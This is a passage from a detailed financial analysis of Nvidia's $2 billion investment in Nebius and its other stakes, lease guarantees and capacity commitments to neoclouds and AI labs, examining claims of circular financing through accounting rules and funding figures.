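The nine-month comparison is probably the fairest for Nvidia, because Nebius received the money in March and could not have turned all of it into delivered racks within one quarter, particularly if it spent some on new sites. Over nine months, the effect on Nvidia's revenue is well under 1%. By comparison, Nvidia's revenue grew by almost $20 billion between the July and October quarters.

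These sums show that the Nebius investment by itself does not explain any noticeable part of Nvidia's growth. But they count only the $2 billion. Equity can also help a company borrow money to buy more chips, so the investment could in principle lead to more than $2 billion in sales. It could also add no sales, if Nebius would have bought the same chips anyway.

### Whether Nebius would have bought the chips anyway

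People who call the deal circular often confuse whether Nvidia's dollars returned to Nvidia with whether Nebius would have bought fewer chips without the investment. Investors trying to judge demand need to know the second, and they can't learn it by tracing the cash.

Suppose Nebius has a site with enough power for 1,000 racks, customers want all of the capacity, and Nvidia can supply the chips. At $4.5 million per rack, filling the site costs $4.5 billion. Nebius has only $2.5 billion and nobody else will provide more, so it can install only 555 racks. Nvidia then invests $2 billion, and Nebius fills the site. The investment adds about 445 racks, or 32,000 GPUs, and up to $1.33 billion in revenue for Nvidia.

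In that case, Nvidia would have paid $2 billion for its stake and earned back about $1 billion on chips it would not otherwise have sold, halving the stake's net cost. A financial investor who bought the same warrant would not earn that profit on chips. This worries critics because a supplier that profits from the resulting sales may fund a customer whose prospects would not persuade anyone else to invest.

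Now suppose Nebius has the same $2.5 billion, but the local grid can power only 555 racks this year. Another $2 billion wouldn't add any racks at that site. Nebius might pay for the racks with Nvidia's cash and save its own for later, or sell fewer shares to other investors. Nvidia's dollars could be traced back to its own revenue, but it would have sold just as many chips without investing. A shortage of chips would have the same effect.

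Nvidia's sales could also rise without any of its dollars coming back. Nebius could spend all of Nvidia's money on land and transformers, which would free other cash for chips it could not otherwise afford. So a contract that banned Nebius from spending the $2 billion on GPUs would do little to settle the argument about circular financing.

Some evidence supports each kind of limit. ServerNews reported in November that Nebius had delayed opening some third-party sites until the first half of 2027, including later stages of a project in New Jersey. The related customer contracts remained in force, so at those sites Nebius was short of finished buildings rather than customers. Nebius also expected 2026 revenue to be at the bottom of its earlier range of $3.0 to $3.4 billion.

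Funding probably mattered more in the spring. For some contracts Nebius signed in the second quarter, customer prepayments covered only 50 to 60% of the required capital expenditure. For comparable contracts in the third quarter, prepayments covered more than 100%, so a shortage of Nvidia's money can't have limited purchases on those contracts.

Other investors might also have provided the $2 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies were charging between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent an NVL72 rack in October 2025, against a full cost of $4.5 million and running costs of about $0.2 million a year. They concluded that a data centre could pay for itself in about a year. That is optimistic for Nebius, because they used on-demand prices, and customers with long contracts usually pay less. Nebius itself estimated a payback period of 19 months for comparable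 contracts of one to three years, counting only revenue. Even so, an asset that might earn back its price in a year or two should attract investors who don't sell chips.

Nebius would most likely have raised at least part of the $2 billion elsewhere, on worse terms or a few months later. So the investment probably led Nebius to make some chip purchases earlier and to add others, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

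The investment probably affected which customers got Nvidia's chips in 2026 more than how many Nvidia sold. If Nvidia was as short of components as Kress said in August, another customer would have bought any rack that Nebius did not. Nvidia has an obvious interest in describing itself as sold out, but doubling its revenue in a year would have been hard if it were struggling to find buyers.

This reasoning depends on the shortage. Once Nvidia can make as many chips as customers want, a neocloud that buys because Nvidia funded it adds to sales. Some of the $2 billion may affect sales after the shortage ends, because Nebius can take years to turn an empty field into a working data centre. Money it spent on greenfield sites in 2026 could lead to chip orders in 2027 or 2028, the years that worry Chanos.

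### How Nvidia records a sale to a company it partly owns

Nvidia records the sale of a chip that ends up at Nebius in the same way as any other sale. Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue, a seller recognises revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, which for hardware is usually at shipment or delivery. Nvidia doesn't have to wait until Nebius has installed the rack or rented it out. Its revenue therefore reflects equipment delivered, which may not be used until months later.

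The $2 billion does not itself count as revenue or as a cost of making sales, because Nvidia exchanged cash for an asset, the warrant. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, which covers the quarter before the deal, lists "strategic investments" among the company's uses of cash, alongside share repurchases. Such investments can affect profit later, because a company normally has to update their value and include the gain or loss in its net income.

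These gains can be large. Nvidia (2026) reported earnings of $2.39 a share for the quarter of the Nebius deal under standard accounting, but $1.87 on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out gains and losses on investments. Nvidia owns stakes in many companies, so Nebius accounts for only some of that difference. Investors worried about circular financing have reason to look at investment gains as well as revenue, because if Nvidia's backing pushes up a customer's share price, Nvidia's reported profit rises even when the customer orders nothing.

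Accounting rules sometimes require a seller to deduct a payment to a customer from its revenue. With a rebate, for example, a company that sells a rack for $3 million and hands $300,000 back to the buyer has revenue of $2.7 million. Calling the $300,000 a marketing fee makes no difference unless the buyer does marketing worth that much. The seller can treat the payment as a separate purchase only if it receives something distinct in return, and it must deduct any amount it pays above fair value. The rule also covers payments to a customer's own customers, so it would still apply if the seller sold through a server maker.

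Companies generally apply the same test when they buy shares in a customer. Suppose Nvidia had paid $120 for each Nebius share when the market price was $95. The extra $25 on each of 21.07 million shares, about $527 million in total, would look very much like a discount on chips, and Nvidia would have to subtract it from revenue as it recorded the related sales. Nvidia actually paid slightly less than the market price, so on the published terms there is no overpayment to deduct.

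The size of the stake also affects how Nvidia accounts for the sales. If Nvidia controlled Nebius, it would have to combine the two companies' accounts and exclude sales between them. If it had significant influence without control, which accountants normally presume from about 20% of the votes, it would generally have to delay recording part of its profit on chips sold to Nebius. Nvidia would have only about 4% of the votes even after exercising the warrant, far below either level, so it can record the whole sale and the whole profit.

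Nvidia can also keep the amount private. American companies have to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, though they don't have to name it. Nebius is too small to reach that threshold, since its entire capital expenditure in the third quarter, including land and construction, equalled 6.3% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. Companies must also disclose important dealings with related parties, but these are mainly companies that one side controls or can strongly influence, and Nvidia's stake in Nebius is probably too small to count.

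Nvidia publishes totals for its revenue from broad groups of customers, the amount that customers owe it, and its commitments to suppliers and customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts those commitments at $540 billion altogether. An outsider can't use any of these totals to work out what Nvidia sold to Nebius. A short table of sales to each company in which Nvidia holds a large stake would answer much of the criticism, and the accounting rules allow Nvidia to publish one.

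None of this amounts to round-tripping. ASC 606 allows a company to record revenue from a contract only if the contract has commercial substance, meaning that it is expected to change the company's future cash flows. This condition is meant to stop companies from inflating their revenue by passing goods back and forth. Sales to Nebius should meet it, because Nvidia gives up chips that cost money to make and Nebius gets equipment that it can rent out.

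The accounts could still be wrong in ways that outsiders can't see. In November 2026, American newspapers reported that the SEC had begun an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry was at an early stage and may end without charges, and the reporters could not establish its exact focus. The published questions concerned Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China, and a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country. No report connected the inquiry to Nvidia's investments in its customers.

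### How much revenue could depend on customers like Nebius

Nebius is one of many neoclouds, and Nvidia's accounts put a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue could depend on funding them. In the October quarter, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue. Hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, which includes Nebius. If every customer in that group depended on Nvidia's money, 41% of Nvidia's total revenue would be in doubt.

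The true figure must be much lower, because the group is mixed. Fortune reported in August that Kress described it as covering "sovereign" customers (governments and national projects), regional neoclouds, companies that run AI on their own premises, and "air-gap" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. A government ministry that pays for its servers out of taxes is not involved in circular financing. Nvidia has not invested in every neocloud either, and those it has invested in also spend money from other sources.

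Nebius might account for about a tenth of Nvidia's sales to customers outside the hyperscalers. Two-thirds of Nebius's third-quarter capital expenditure is $4.9 billion, compared with $47.5 billion in Nvidia sales to all such customers. The comparison is rough because the two companies' quarters end almost a month apart and Nebius may pay for equipment before or after Nvidia records the sale. The $4.9 billion also covers all of Nebius's spending on racks, whoever provided the money.

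In the July quarter, hyperscalers spent $48.7 billion with Nvidia and all other customers spent $40.3 billion, Chen (2026) reported in *Chart*, a piece for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Nvidia had told investors that its year-on-year growth had sped up for four quarters in a row. A second chart Chen published the same day showed that all of this acceleration came from customers other than the hyperscalers. These customers are also more likely than hyperscalers to need Nvidia's help.

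In the October quarter, however, sales to hyperscalers grew faster than sales to everyone else, rising 23% from the previous quarter compared with 18%. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, but this one counts against the idea that Nvidia needs customers like Nebius to keep growing.

The split is less useful for measuring circular financing as a whole. When a hyperscaler buys racks and rents them to an AI lab that Nvidia has funded, the sale appears in the $60.1 billion, even though some of the rent may come from Nvidia's investment. So the $47.5 billion misses some sales that depend indirectly on Nvidia's money, even though it is too high as an estimate of sales to neoclouds.

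## How the stake helps Nebius raise other money

Nvidia's $2 billion can support much more than $2 billion of spending, because it is equity. If Nebius failed, its lenders would have a claim on its assets before Nvidia and the other shareholders. The investment therefore makes it safer to lend to Nebius, and Nebius can spend the loans on more chips.

### Why lenders want equity beneath their loans

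Suppose a neocloud builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion from a bank. If the business fails and the bank sells the data centre for $8.5 billion, the bank gets its $8 billion back and the shareholders get $0.5 billion. If the bank had lent the whole $10 billion, it would have lost $1.5 billion. Shareholders take the first losses, so in this example the data centre can lose 20% of its value before the bank loses anything.

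This protection shrinks quickly because chips lose value fast. Nebius spreads the cost of a server over five years (four until early 2026), according to *Nebius Group N.V* (2026), a research note based on the company's SEC filings. After one year the server has lost a fifth of its book value, which equals all the equity in the example. Lenders therefore want fast repayment, or a customer under contract whose payments will cover the loan.

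A simple formula gives the amount of spending that a sum of equity can support:

total spending = equity ÷ (1 − share of the cost that others fund)

"Others" means lenders and customers who pay in advance. If they fund 80% of the cost, equity must cover the remaining 20%, so $2 billion of equity would support a total cost of $10 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.20).

| Share that others fund | Spending that $2 billion supports | Part of it that buys server racks (two-thirds) |
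|---|---|---|
| 75% | $8.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 80% | $10.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 85% | $13.3 billion | $8.9 billion |

The last column uses the Bank of Italy economists' estimate of the share of a data centre's cost that goes on racks. Even $8.9 billion would be only about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October 2026, but it is several times what Nvidia invested.

The calculation assumes that Nebius puts all of the $2 billion into capital expenditure and none into interest or running costs. It also assumes that others will keep funding the same share as Nebius grows, and that a lack of equity limits its spending. The last assumption is doubtful, given the delays at some of Nebius's sites. The formula would give the same result if the $2 billion came from a pension fund.

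### What Nebius raised in 2026

Convertible notes brought in the most money. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Lenders accept a low interest rate because they profit if the shares rise far enough.

| Source | When in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash already held | Start of the year | $3.7 billion |
| Nvidia's warrant | March | $2.0 billion |
| Other share sales | January to June | $2.8 billion |
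| Convertible notes | March | $4.3 billion |
| Convertible notes | August | $5.75 billion |
| Customer prepayments | January to September | $7.8 billion |
| Asset-backed loan | July | $0.8 billion |
| Loan from Citi | October | up to $3.5 billion |

Excluding the opening cash and the Citi loan, Nebius raised about $23.5 billion. Nvidia provided about a twelfth of that, and all the buyers of shares, including Nvidia, provided about a fifth. If convertible notes count as debt, the share that others funded is therefore close to the 80% in the example.

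Nebius probably made many of its other share sales through an at-the-market programme, in which a company sells new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the current price. In November 2025 it planned one for up to 25 million shares, according to Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta* (2025). The August notes grew from a planned $4.5 billion to $5.75 billion by the time the sale closed, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nebius Group's Upsized $5.75 Billion Convertible Senior Notes Offering* (2026).

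The prepayment figure comes from 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter results. It measures the increase in the service that Nebius owes to customers who have already paid. Nebius depends heavily on prepayments, which made up $4.40 billion of the $4.50 billion in cash that its operations generated in the first half of 2026. Unlike equity, a prepayment obliges Nebius to deliver capacity on time and at the agreed price.

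The July loan was Nebius's first asset-backed borrowing. Nebius (2026) said the loan was secured by chips already in service and by the payments due under a contract with an investment-grade customer.

The Citi loan is a bridge facility, a short loan that the borrower expects to replace with a longer one. According to *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026), Nebius pledged substantially all of its assets and must repay the loan by 16 October 2027. The interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, and rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days to a maximum of 3.50 points above it. If Nebius borrowed the full $3.5 billion, the interest above SOFR would cost $96 million a year at first and $122.5 million at the maximum. Nebius has not disclosed how much it has drawn.

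### What is left to find for 2027

In March 2026 Nebius planned to fund 60% of its growth from customer prepayments, mostly from Microsoft and Meta, and 40% from equity and debt (Sterling, 2026, *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise*). By November management expected prepayments and asset-backed borrowing together to cover about 75% to 85% of the $40 to $45 billion Nebius plans to spend in 2027.

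The remainder depends on which ends of those ranges turn out to be right:

- lowest: 15% of $40 billion = $6.0 billion
- highest: 25% of $45 billion = $11.25 billion

Nebius had $7.43 billion in cash at the end of September, which looks like enough for the low end. But it planned to spend about $11.6 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and only about $2 billion of the roughly $10 billion in prepayments it forecast for the year was still to come. Unless it raised more or earned it from operations, it would enter 2027 with around $1.5 billion, even after drawing the whole Citi loan, which it would have to repay by October. Nebius forecasts revenue of $12 to $13 billion for 2027, which should help, though customers will have paid some of that in advance.

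The 75% to 85% target is uncertain. Nebius expects $17 to $20 billion in prepayments in 2027, so asset-backed lenders would have to provide between $10 billion and $21 billion. The July loan raised $775 million. Nebius has more than $40 billion of other contracted revenue from investment-grade customers to borrow against, and it expects similarly attractive terms, but it has not yet raised nearly this much through asset-backed loans. Each ten percentage points short of the target would add $4 to $4.5 billion to the gap, at least twice what Nvidia invested.

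Nebius builds so fast that it has probably spent Nvidia's cash by now. The investment still protects lenders because the buildings and chips it paid for remain on the balance sheet, but that protection shrinks as the chips age. A company that keeps borrowing to grow also needs new equity or profits. In its November letter to shareholders, Nebius said its options for funding the rest of its expansion included equity, corporate debt and its own cash.

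### What the borrowing costs

Nebius's interest expense rose from $61.5 million in all of 2025 to $182.8 million in the first half of 2026, and was $112.5 million in the third quarter. That was about 11% of the quarter's revenue and more than twice its operating profit of $50.4 million. Interest is a large part of why Nebius made a net loss of $37.5 million on its continuing businesses that quarter, even though its operations had become profitable.

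The interest rates on the convertible notes look low, at 0.50% for one of the August series, but they don't include the extra amount Nebius has to repay if the holders never convert. On the $10.1 billion of notes it sold in 2026, it would repay about $11.9 billion.

If the holders do convert, the other shareholders bear the cost. In August, Nebius issued about 15.8 million shares to retire $800 million of notes it had sold in 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nebius Group Announces Pricing of Upsized Private Offering of $5.0 Billion* (2026). Those shares were worth about $3.5 billion at that week's price of $223.90, and the debt they replaced carried interest of only 2% and 3%.

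### Whether Nvidia's name makes money cheaper

The investor Joe Kaiser told Fortune that lenders charge neoclouds less because Nvidia backs them. He was worried about what Nvidia's guarantees were worth. A guarantee lowers interest rates because the lender can collect from Nvidia if the neocloud can't pay. The Nebius warrant gives lenders no such claim, but Nvidia's involvement might still reassure them if they believe Nvidia has looked closely at Nebius's prospects or would rescue a company it partly owns.

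Nebius sold convertible notes six months before Nvidia's investment, within a week of the investment's announcement, and again five months later, so comparing the terms is a rough test of whether the stake helped it raise other money. The table draws on the company's announcements of September 2025 (Nebius (2025)) and March 2026 (Nebius (2026)), and on StorageNewsletter for August. The conversion premium is how far the conversion price was above the share price at the time. The last column combines the interest with the extra amount due when the notes mature.

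| Notes | Interest rate | Conversion premium | Repayment, as share of amount borrowed | Yearly cost if never converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, due 2030 | 1.00% | 50% | 115% | 3.8% |
| September 2025, due 2032 | 2.75% | 50% | 115% | 4.6% |
| March 2026, due 2031 | 1.25% | 57.5% | 120% | 4.8% |
| March 2026, due 2033 | 2.625% | 55% | 120% | 5.0% |
| August 2026, due 2030 | 0.50% | 40% | 110% | 3.2% |
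| August 2026, due 2034 | 4.50% | 45% | 125% | 7.1% |

The September and March notes are the best comparison, because both sets run for five and seven years. As debt alone, the March notes, issued after Nvidia invested, were more expensive by about a percentage point for five years and less than half a point for seven. In return, lenders accepted a higher conversion premium, so existing shareholders would give up fewer shares per dollar borrowed. This looks more like Nebius accepting higher debt costs for less dilution than getting a discount.

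Demand was also strong before the deal. Nebius enlarged the September 2025 sale from $2.0 billion to $2.75 billion, the same month it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. It enlarged the March sale by less, from $3.75 billion to $4.0 billion, before the buyer exercised an option to buy more.

This test is weak because Nebius had more debt in March than in September, and general interest rates and the volatility of its shares also affect the terms. In June 2025, when Nvidia owned about half a percent of Nebius, TechNode Global was already calling the company "Nvidia-backed" in a report on notes that paid 2% and 3%. The comparison can therefore only test the effect of a larger stake. Nvidia may have helped Nebius borrow more than it otherwise could at those rates, but the terms don't show a clear saving.

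The asset-backed loan in July was cheap, at 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, but the customer's credit explains this better than Nvidia's backing does. The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group secures $775 million debt facility for AI cloud infrastructure* explained that the lenders were relying on the chips and the contract more than on Nebius's own balance sheet. Volozh had also predicted such loans before Nvidia's investment. Capital Brief's *Neocloud Nebius inks USD3b deal with Meta, posts soaring Q3 sales* reported that he wrote in a November 2025 letter to shareholders that he expected asset-backed debt "on attractive terms". According to Cunha, who writes an investing newsletter, Volozh expected this because the company's largest customers had strong credit.

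Nvidia also put $2 billion into CoreWeave, in January 2026. That August, CoreWeave was preparing to borrow at 4.25 to 4.50 points above SOFR but ended up paying 5.50 points above it, which came to 10.44% a year including SOFR and fees. The two companies' loans differ, since Nebius's had an investment-grade customer behind it and CoreWeave already owed far more. But if Nvidia's backing influenced lenders much, CoreWeave should have found it easier to borrow.

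Nvidia's investment probably helped Nebius most through the share price. Nebius shares cost about $96.40 the day before the announcement and $116.33 on 17 March, the last price before Nebius set the terms of its notes. Holders can convert the March notes into about 23.8 million shares. If Nebius had applied the same conversion premiums to the lower price, they could have converted them into about 28.8 million. The higher price therefore lets the other shareholders keep a larger part of the company if the notes are converted, but this benefit is due to Nvidia only to the extent that its investment caused the rise.

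### How the shares reacted in March and July

Nebius shares closed about 14% higher on 11 March, and some reports that day put the rise as high as 16%. The shares kept rising over the following days, but Nebius also had a new contract with Meta, which would by itself have raised the company's value.

The July rise is odder because Nvidia's filing disclosed a stake that was already public. Nebius shares rose more than 7% before the market opened on Monday 20 July, The Moscow Times reported, and 18% to 19% on 21 July, according to news reports. For a company worth more than $40 billion, an 18% gain adds over $7 billion in market value.

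Some investors may have mistaken the filing for a new purchase. Others had better reasons to buy. Webull's *Nebius Stock in Focus After $775 Million Secured Debt Facility* reports that Nebius had announced its first asset-backed loan on 17 July and a new model for working with partners the same week. Rental prices were also rising, and Nebius charged over 30% more for older GPUs in contracts signed in the second quarter than in those signed in the first. The shares had also fallen about 35% from their record of $299.86 on 22 June, and a stock that has dropped so far in a month can bounce back sharply on modest news.

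A one-day rise isn't enough to tell how much each of these causes contributed or whether the new price is justified. Similar news can also push the shares in opposite directions. They rose after the $775 million loan in July but fell 7.3% to $158.89 on 22 October, when Nebius announced the much larger Citi loan, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). By then investors were nervous about neoclouds' debts. A fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds had set off a sell-off the week before, according to Reuters' *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026).

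A higher share price also brings Nebius no money until it sells securities. In March it sold notes within a week of the rise, so the rise directly improved the terms. After the one-day jump in July, the next big sale came a month later, at a price of $223.90, and nobody can say how much of that price was due to the jump.

### What Nvidia has gained

Nvidia paid about $2.03 billion for its Nebius holding, including the $25 million it spent in 2024. By the summer of 2026 the holding was worth about $5 billion. Each value below is the share price multiplied by 22.26 million, the number of shares covered by the warrant plus the older shares, assuming Nvidia has sold none of them.

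| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June (record high) | $299.86 | $6.7 billion |
| 19 August | $223.90 | $5.0 billion |
| 26 August | $213.93 | $4.8 billion |
| 22 October | $158.89 | $3.5 billion |

At the October price, Nvidia was still up about $1.5 billion, or roughly 75% in seven months. The shares fell sharply again in the first half of November, so the gain probably shrank.

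Nvidia would normally include changes in the value of such a stake in its net income each quarter, usually below operating profit, as other income or gains on investments. A warrant that costs almost nothing to exercise would normally affect profit in much the same way. Between 19 August and 22 October, the holding lost about $1.4 billion in value. If a quarter had started and ended on those dates, Nvidia would have reported a loss of that size on the stake, regardless of how many chips it sold to Nebius.

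Nebius has had gains of the same kind. In the first half of 2026, it marked up its stake in ClickHouse, a private software company, by $780.6 million. Nebius reported a net profit of $430.8 million for those six months, although its operations lost $303.9 million. Its revenue of $981.3 million excludes the ClickHouse gain, which didn't come from sales to customers.

A rise in Nebius's share price isn't revenue for Nvidia either, because revenue comes from supplying goods or services to customers. The rise also brings in no cash unless Nvidia sells its shares. Nvidia leaves these gains out of its adjusted earnings, and investors who want to know how many chips customers are buying should do the same.

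## Nvidia's other investments in and guarantees for cloud customers

Nebius received only a small part of the money Nvidia has invested in other companies. Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the July quarter that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to 26 July 2026, more than half of the cash its operations generated. It spent $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. Nvidia has also promised to pay some customers' rent if they default, and to rent computing capacity that others can't sell. These promises cost little or nothing at first but could end up costing much more than its shares in neoclouds.

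### Buying shares

In January 2026, Nvidia paid CoreWeave $2 billion at once and received about 22.9 million shares at $87.20 each. As with Nebius, CoreWeave does not have to repay the money, its lenders have more protection, and Nvidia can profit from both the shares and the sale of chips.

Nvidia made a different kind of deal with IREN, a neocloud that began as a Bitcoin miner. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had received a five-year right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each, for a total of up to $2.1 billion. As with an ordinary warrant, Nvidia pays only if it decides to buy. If the shares reached $100, it could buy all 30 million for $900 million less than their market value, and if they stayed below $70, it could let the right lapse. IREN gets no cash from the right until Nvidia uses it, whereas Nebius received its $2 billion immediately.

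The CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN deals each involve about $2 billion and come with a target of around 5 gigawatts of Nvidia-based data centres. These similar terms look more like a standard offer than three separate judgments of what each company needed, although Nvidia has not described them that way.

Nvidia reported $98.9 billion of investments in other companies at the end of the July quarter, including public shares, private shares and warrants. These companies include AI labs and suppliers as well as neoclouds. The value of the public shares Nvidia classed as current assets rose from $12.9 billion in January to $30.2 billion in April and $42.8 billion in July. New purchases account for only part of the increase. Share prices also rose, and some private companies in which Nvidia already held shares went public.

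### Guaranteeing leases

Before a neocloud can install chips, it needs a site with electricity and an empty building, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". Landlords often borrow to construct the building and want a tenant who will still be paying rent years later. A young company with large debts can't offer much assurance of that. Under a lease guarantee, Nvidia promises to pay the landlord some or all of what the tenant owes if the tenant defaults.

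Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million in lease obligations for Nscale, a British neocloud that was leasing a site in Texas, and received warrants in return. If Nscale pays its rent throughout, Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee and keeps the warrants. If Nscale defaults, Nvidia has to pay the landlord, up to whatever remains of the maximum.

That maximum falls over time. Nvidia said in its July-quarter filing that its exposure under guarantees for AI clouds (its term for neoclouds and similar companies) shrinks as the tenants pay their landlords over five to seven years. If Nscale's guarantee ran for six years and shrank evenly, a default after two years would cost Nvidia at most about $574 million.

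The guarantee covers the site, not the chips, which Nscale still has to pay for. But Nscale can't use chips without a building, so the guarantee may lead to chip sales even if Nvidia never pays anything under it.

In July, Nvidia's lease guarantees for AI clouds totaled $3.5 billion. The tenants had placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds it and Nvidia can use it to cover part of any loss. Nvidia records the guarantees as derivatives and estimated that their fair value was not significant. In effect, it considered a large payout unlikely. The $3.5 billion therefore appears in the notes to the accounts rather than as debt on the balance sheet.

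### Promising to buy capacity

CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, through April 2032. The agreement had an initial value of $6.3 billion, or about $960 million a year if spread evenly over the period. If other customers rented 80% of the capacity in a given year, Nvidia would pay about $190 million for the rest. Nvidia owes nothing if CoreWeave fails to deliver a working service.

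When Nvidia has to pay under this agreement, it gets computing time it can use for its own research, which a landlord's guarantee would not provide. But it pays most when customers want the least capacity, which is probably also when computing time is cheapest. The agreement shifts the risk of weak demand from CoreWeave and its lenders to Nvidia.

Of the three kinds of support, this comes closest to Nvidia paying for its own sales, because Nvidia may rent chips that it sold to CoreWeave. If it paid more than the computing time was worth, the accounting rules on payments to customers would require it to subtract the excess from its revenue. Parekh wrote that Nvidia had earlier agreed to pay CoreWeave $1.3 billion to rent back its own chips, in a deal called Project Osprey.

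By July 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy $36 billion of cloud capacity under what it calls AI cloud agreements. In these agreements, a cloud provider buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from the provider. The provider can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. If the agreement meets certain criteria, Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue from those customers.

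These terms are generous to the neocloud, which can sell its capacity to someone else if demand is strong and still has a guaranteed buyer if it isn't. Nvidia expected to owe nothing under these agreements before the end of January 2027, then up to $6 billion in the following year and $8 billion in the year after that. So Nvidia can record the chip sales well before anyone knows whether it will have to rent the capacity.

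Nvidia has combined these kinds of support for Firmus, an Australian neocloud whose stock-market listing failed in October 2026. Nvidia had invested in Firmus's last three funding rounds, and in June it agreed to backstop the company's purchase of server racks containing at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth an estimated $15 billion. After the listing failed, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information. Firmus was trying to raise at least $2 billion privately, and the talks could still have ended without a deal.

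That autumn, Nvidia also began offering neoclouds shorter credit support in exchange for a smaller share of their revenue. This would limit how long Nvidia carried the risk, but the neoclouds would have to find their own customers sooner.

| Support | What Nvidia pays | When | What it receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | A fixed sum | At the start | Shares, which may rise or fall | CoreWeave, $2 billion |
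| Lease guarantee | Some or all of the rent owed, up to a limit | Only if the tenant defaults | Warrants, in Nscale's case | Nscale, up to $860.3 million |
| Capacity purchase commitment | The price of capacity that others don't rent | During the contract | Computing time, and sometimes a share of revenue | CoreWeave, $6.3 billion |

Nvidia also provides vendor financing by giving some investment-grade customers extra time to pay. According to the July-quarter filing, they may get between 90 days and a year for large data centres. This seems inconsistent with Nvidia's 2025 memo, but few neoclouds would qualify.

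### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Ohio guarantees

Nvidia's largest investments and guarantees are for AI labs. It has a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, much less than the $100 billion investment it announced in September 2025. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's systems. By August 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading labs, including a little under $20 billion in Anthropic and others besides OpenAI.

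OpenAI also benefits from an Nvidia guarantee that is much larger than Nvidia's stake in the company. SB Energy, a data centre developer, is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where an OpenAI affiliate will be the tenant. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of the tenant's obligations, up to $105 billion. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the contract as a residual value guarantee and reports that Nvidia redacted the tenant's name from the published copy. But Nvidia identified the tenant as an OpenAI affiliate in the main text of the same filing.

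A residual value guarantee makes up the difference if an asset or lease is worth less than a set minimum. Suppose a landlord is counting on $10 billion from the rest of a lease, but the tenant defaults and the best replacement will pay only $7 billion. If the guaranteed minimum is $10 billion, the guarantor owes $3 billion. The guarantor's loss depends on both whether the tenant defaults and what someone else would pay for the site.

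The Ohio guarantees are narrower than this example. They cover only defined portions of the lease and power payments. Nvidia has to pay only after certain defaults by the tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, and OpenAI must then reimburse it. OpenAI's duty to reimburse Nvidia would be worth much less if the tenant defaulted because OpenAI had run out of cash than if OpenAI still had money.

Nvidia's exposure will also build up slowly. SB Energy is constructing the site in nine phases and expects to finish the first during Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which runs from early 2028 to January 2029. The guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins, and the amount falls over the 20-year lease. If the phases were equal, a default soon after the first one opened would expose Nvidia to about $11.7 billion, a ninth of the $105 billion.

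The guarantees can also end early, for example if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. This fits Nvidia's argument that it is supporting customers only until lenders trust them. In the meantime, OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the site, with limited exceptions. This leaves other chip makers little chance of selling to one of the largest planned data centre sites in the world.

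Nvidia owns shares in the tenant's parent company and in SB Energy, according to Parekh, and it expects to sell the project's chips. If the project succeeds, Nvidia could profit from both stakes and the chip sales. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia could lose its investment and a large customer while owing the landlord money.

Technopolis News cited reports that Kress had cut the guarantee from $250 billion. The guarantee could still grow, because Nvidia has an option, at its sole discretion, to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. At the same amount per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion.

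Nvidia may also give this kind of help to a lab other than OpenAI. In August, Kress said Nvidia planned to provide credit support for nearly two gigawatts of computing for "another frontier AI lab", which she did not name, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026).

### What the $170 billion consists of

The Information's October 2026 tally of more than $170 billion consisted of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest in AI cloud companies. Dina noted that the figure also covered large customers other than neoclouds, although the headline mentioned only neoclouds.

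The first part matches four items in Nvidia's filing for the July quarter.

| Item in the filing | Amount | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantees | $105.0 billion | OpenAI's affiliate |
| AI cloud agreements | $36.0 billion | AI clouds, which Nvidia did not name |
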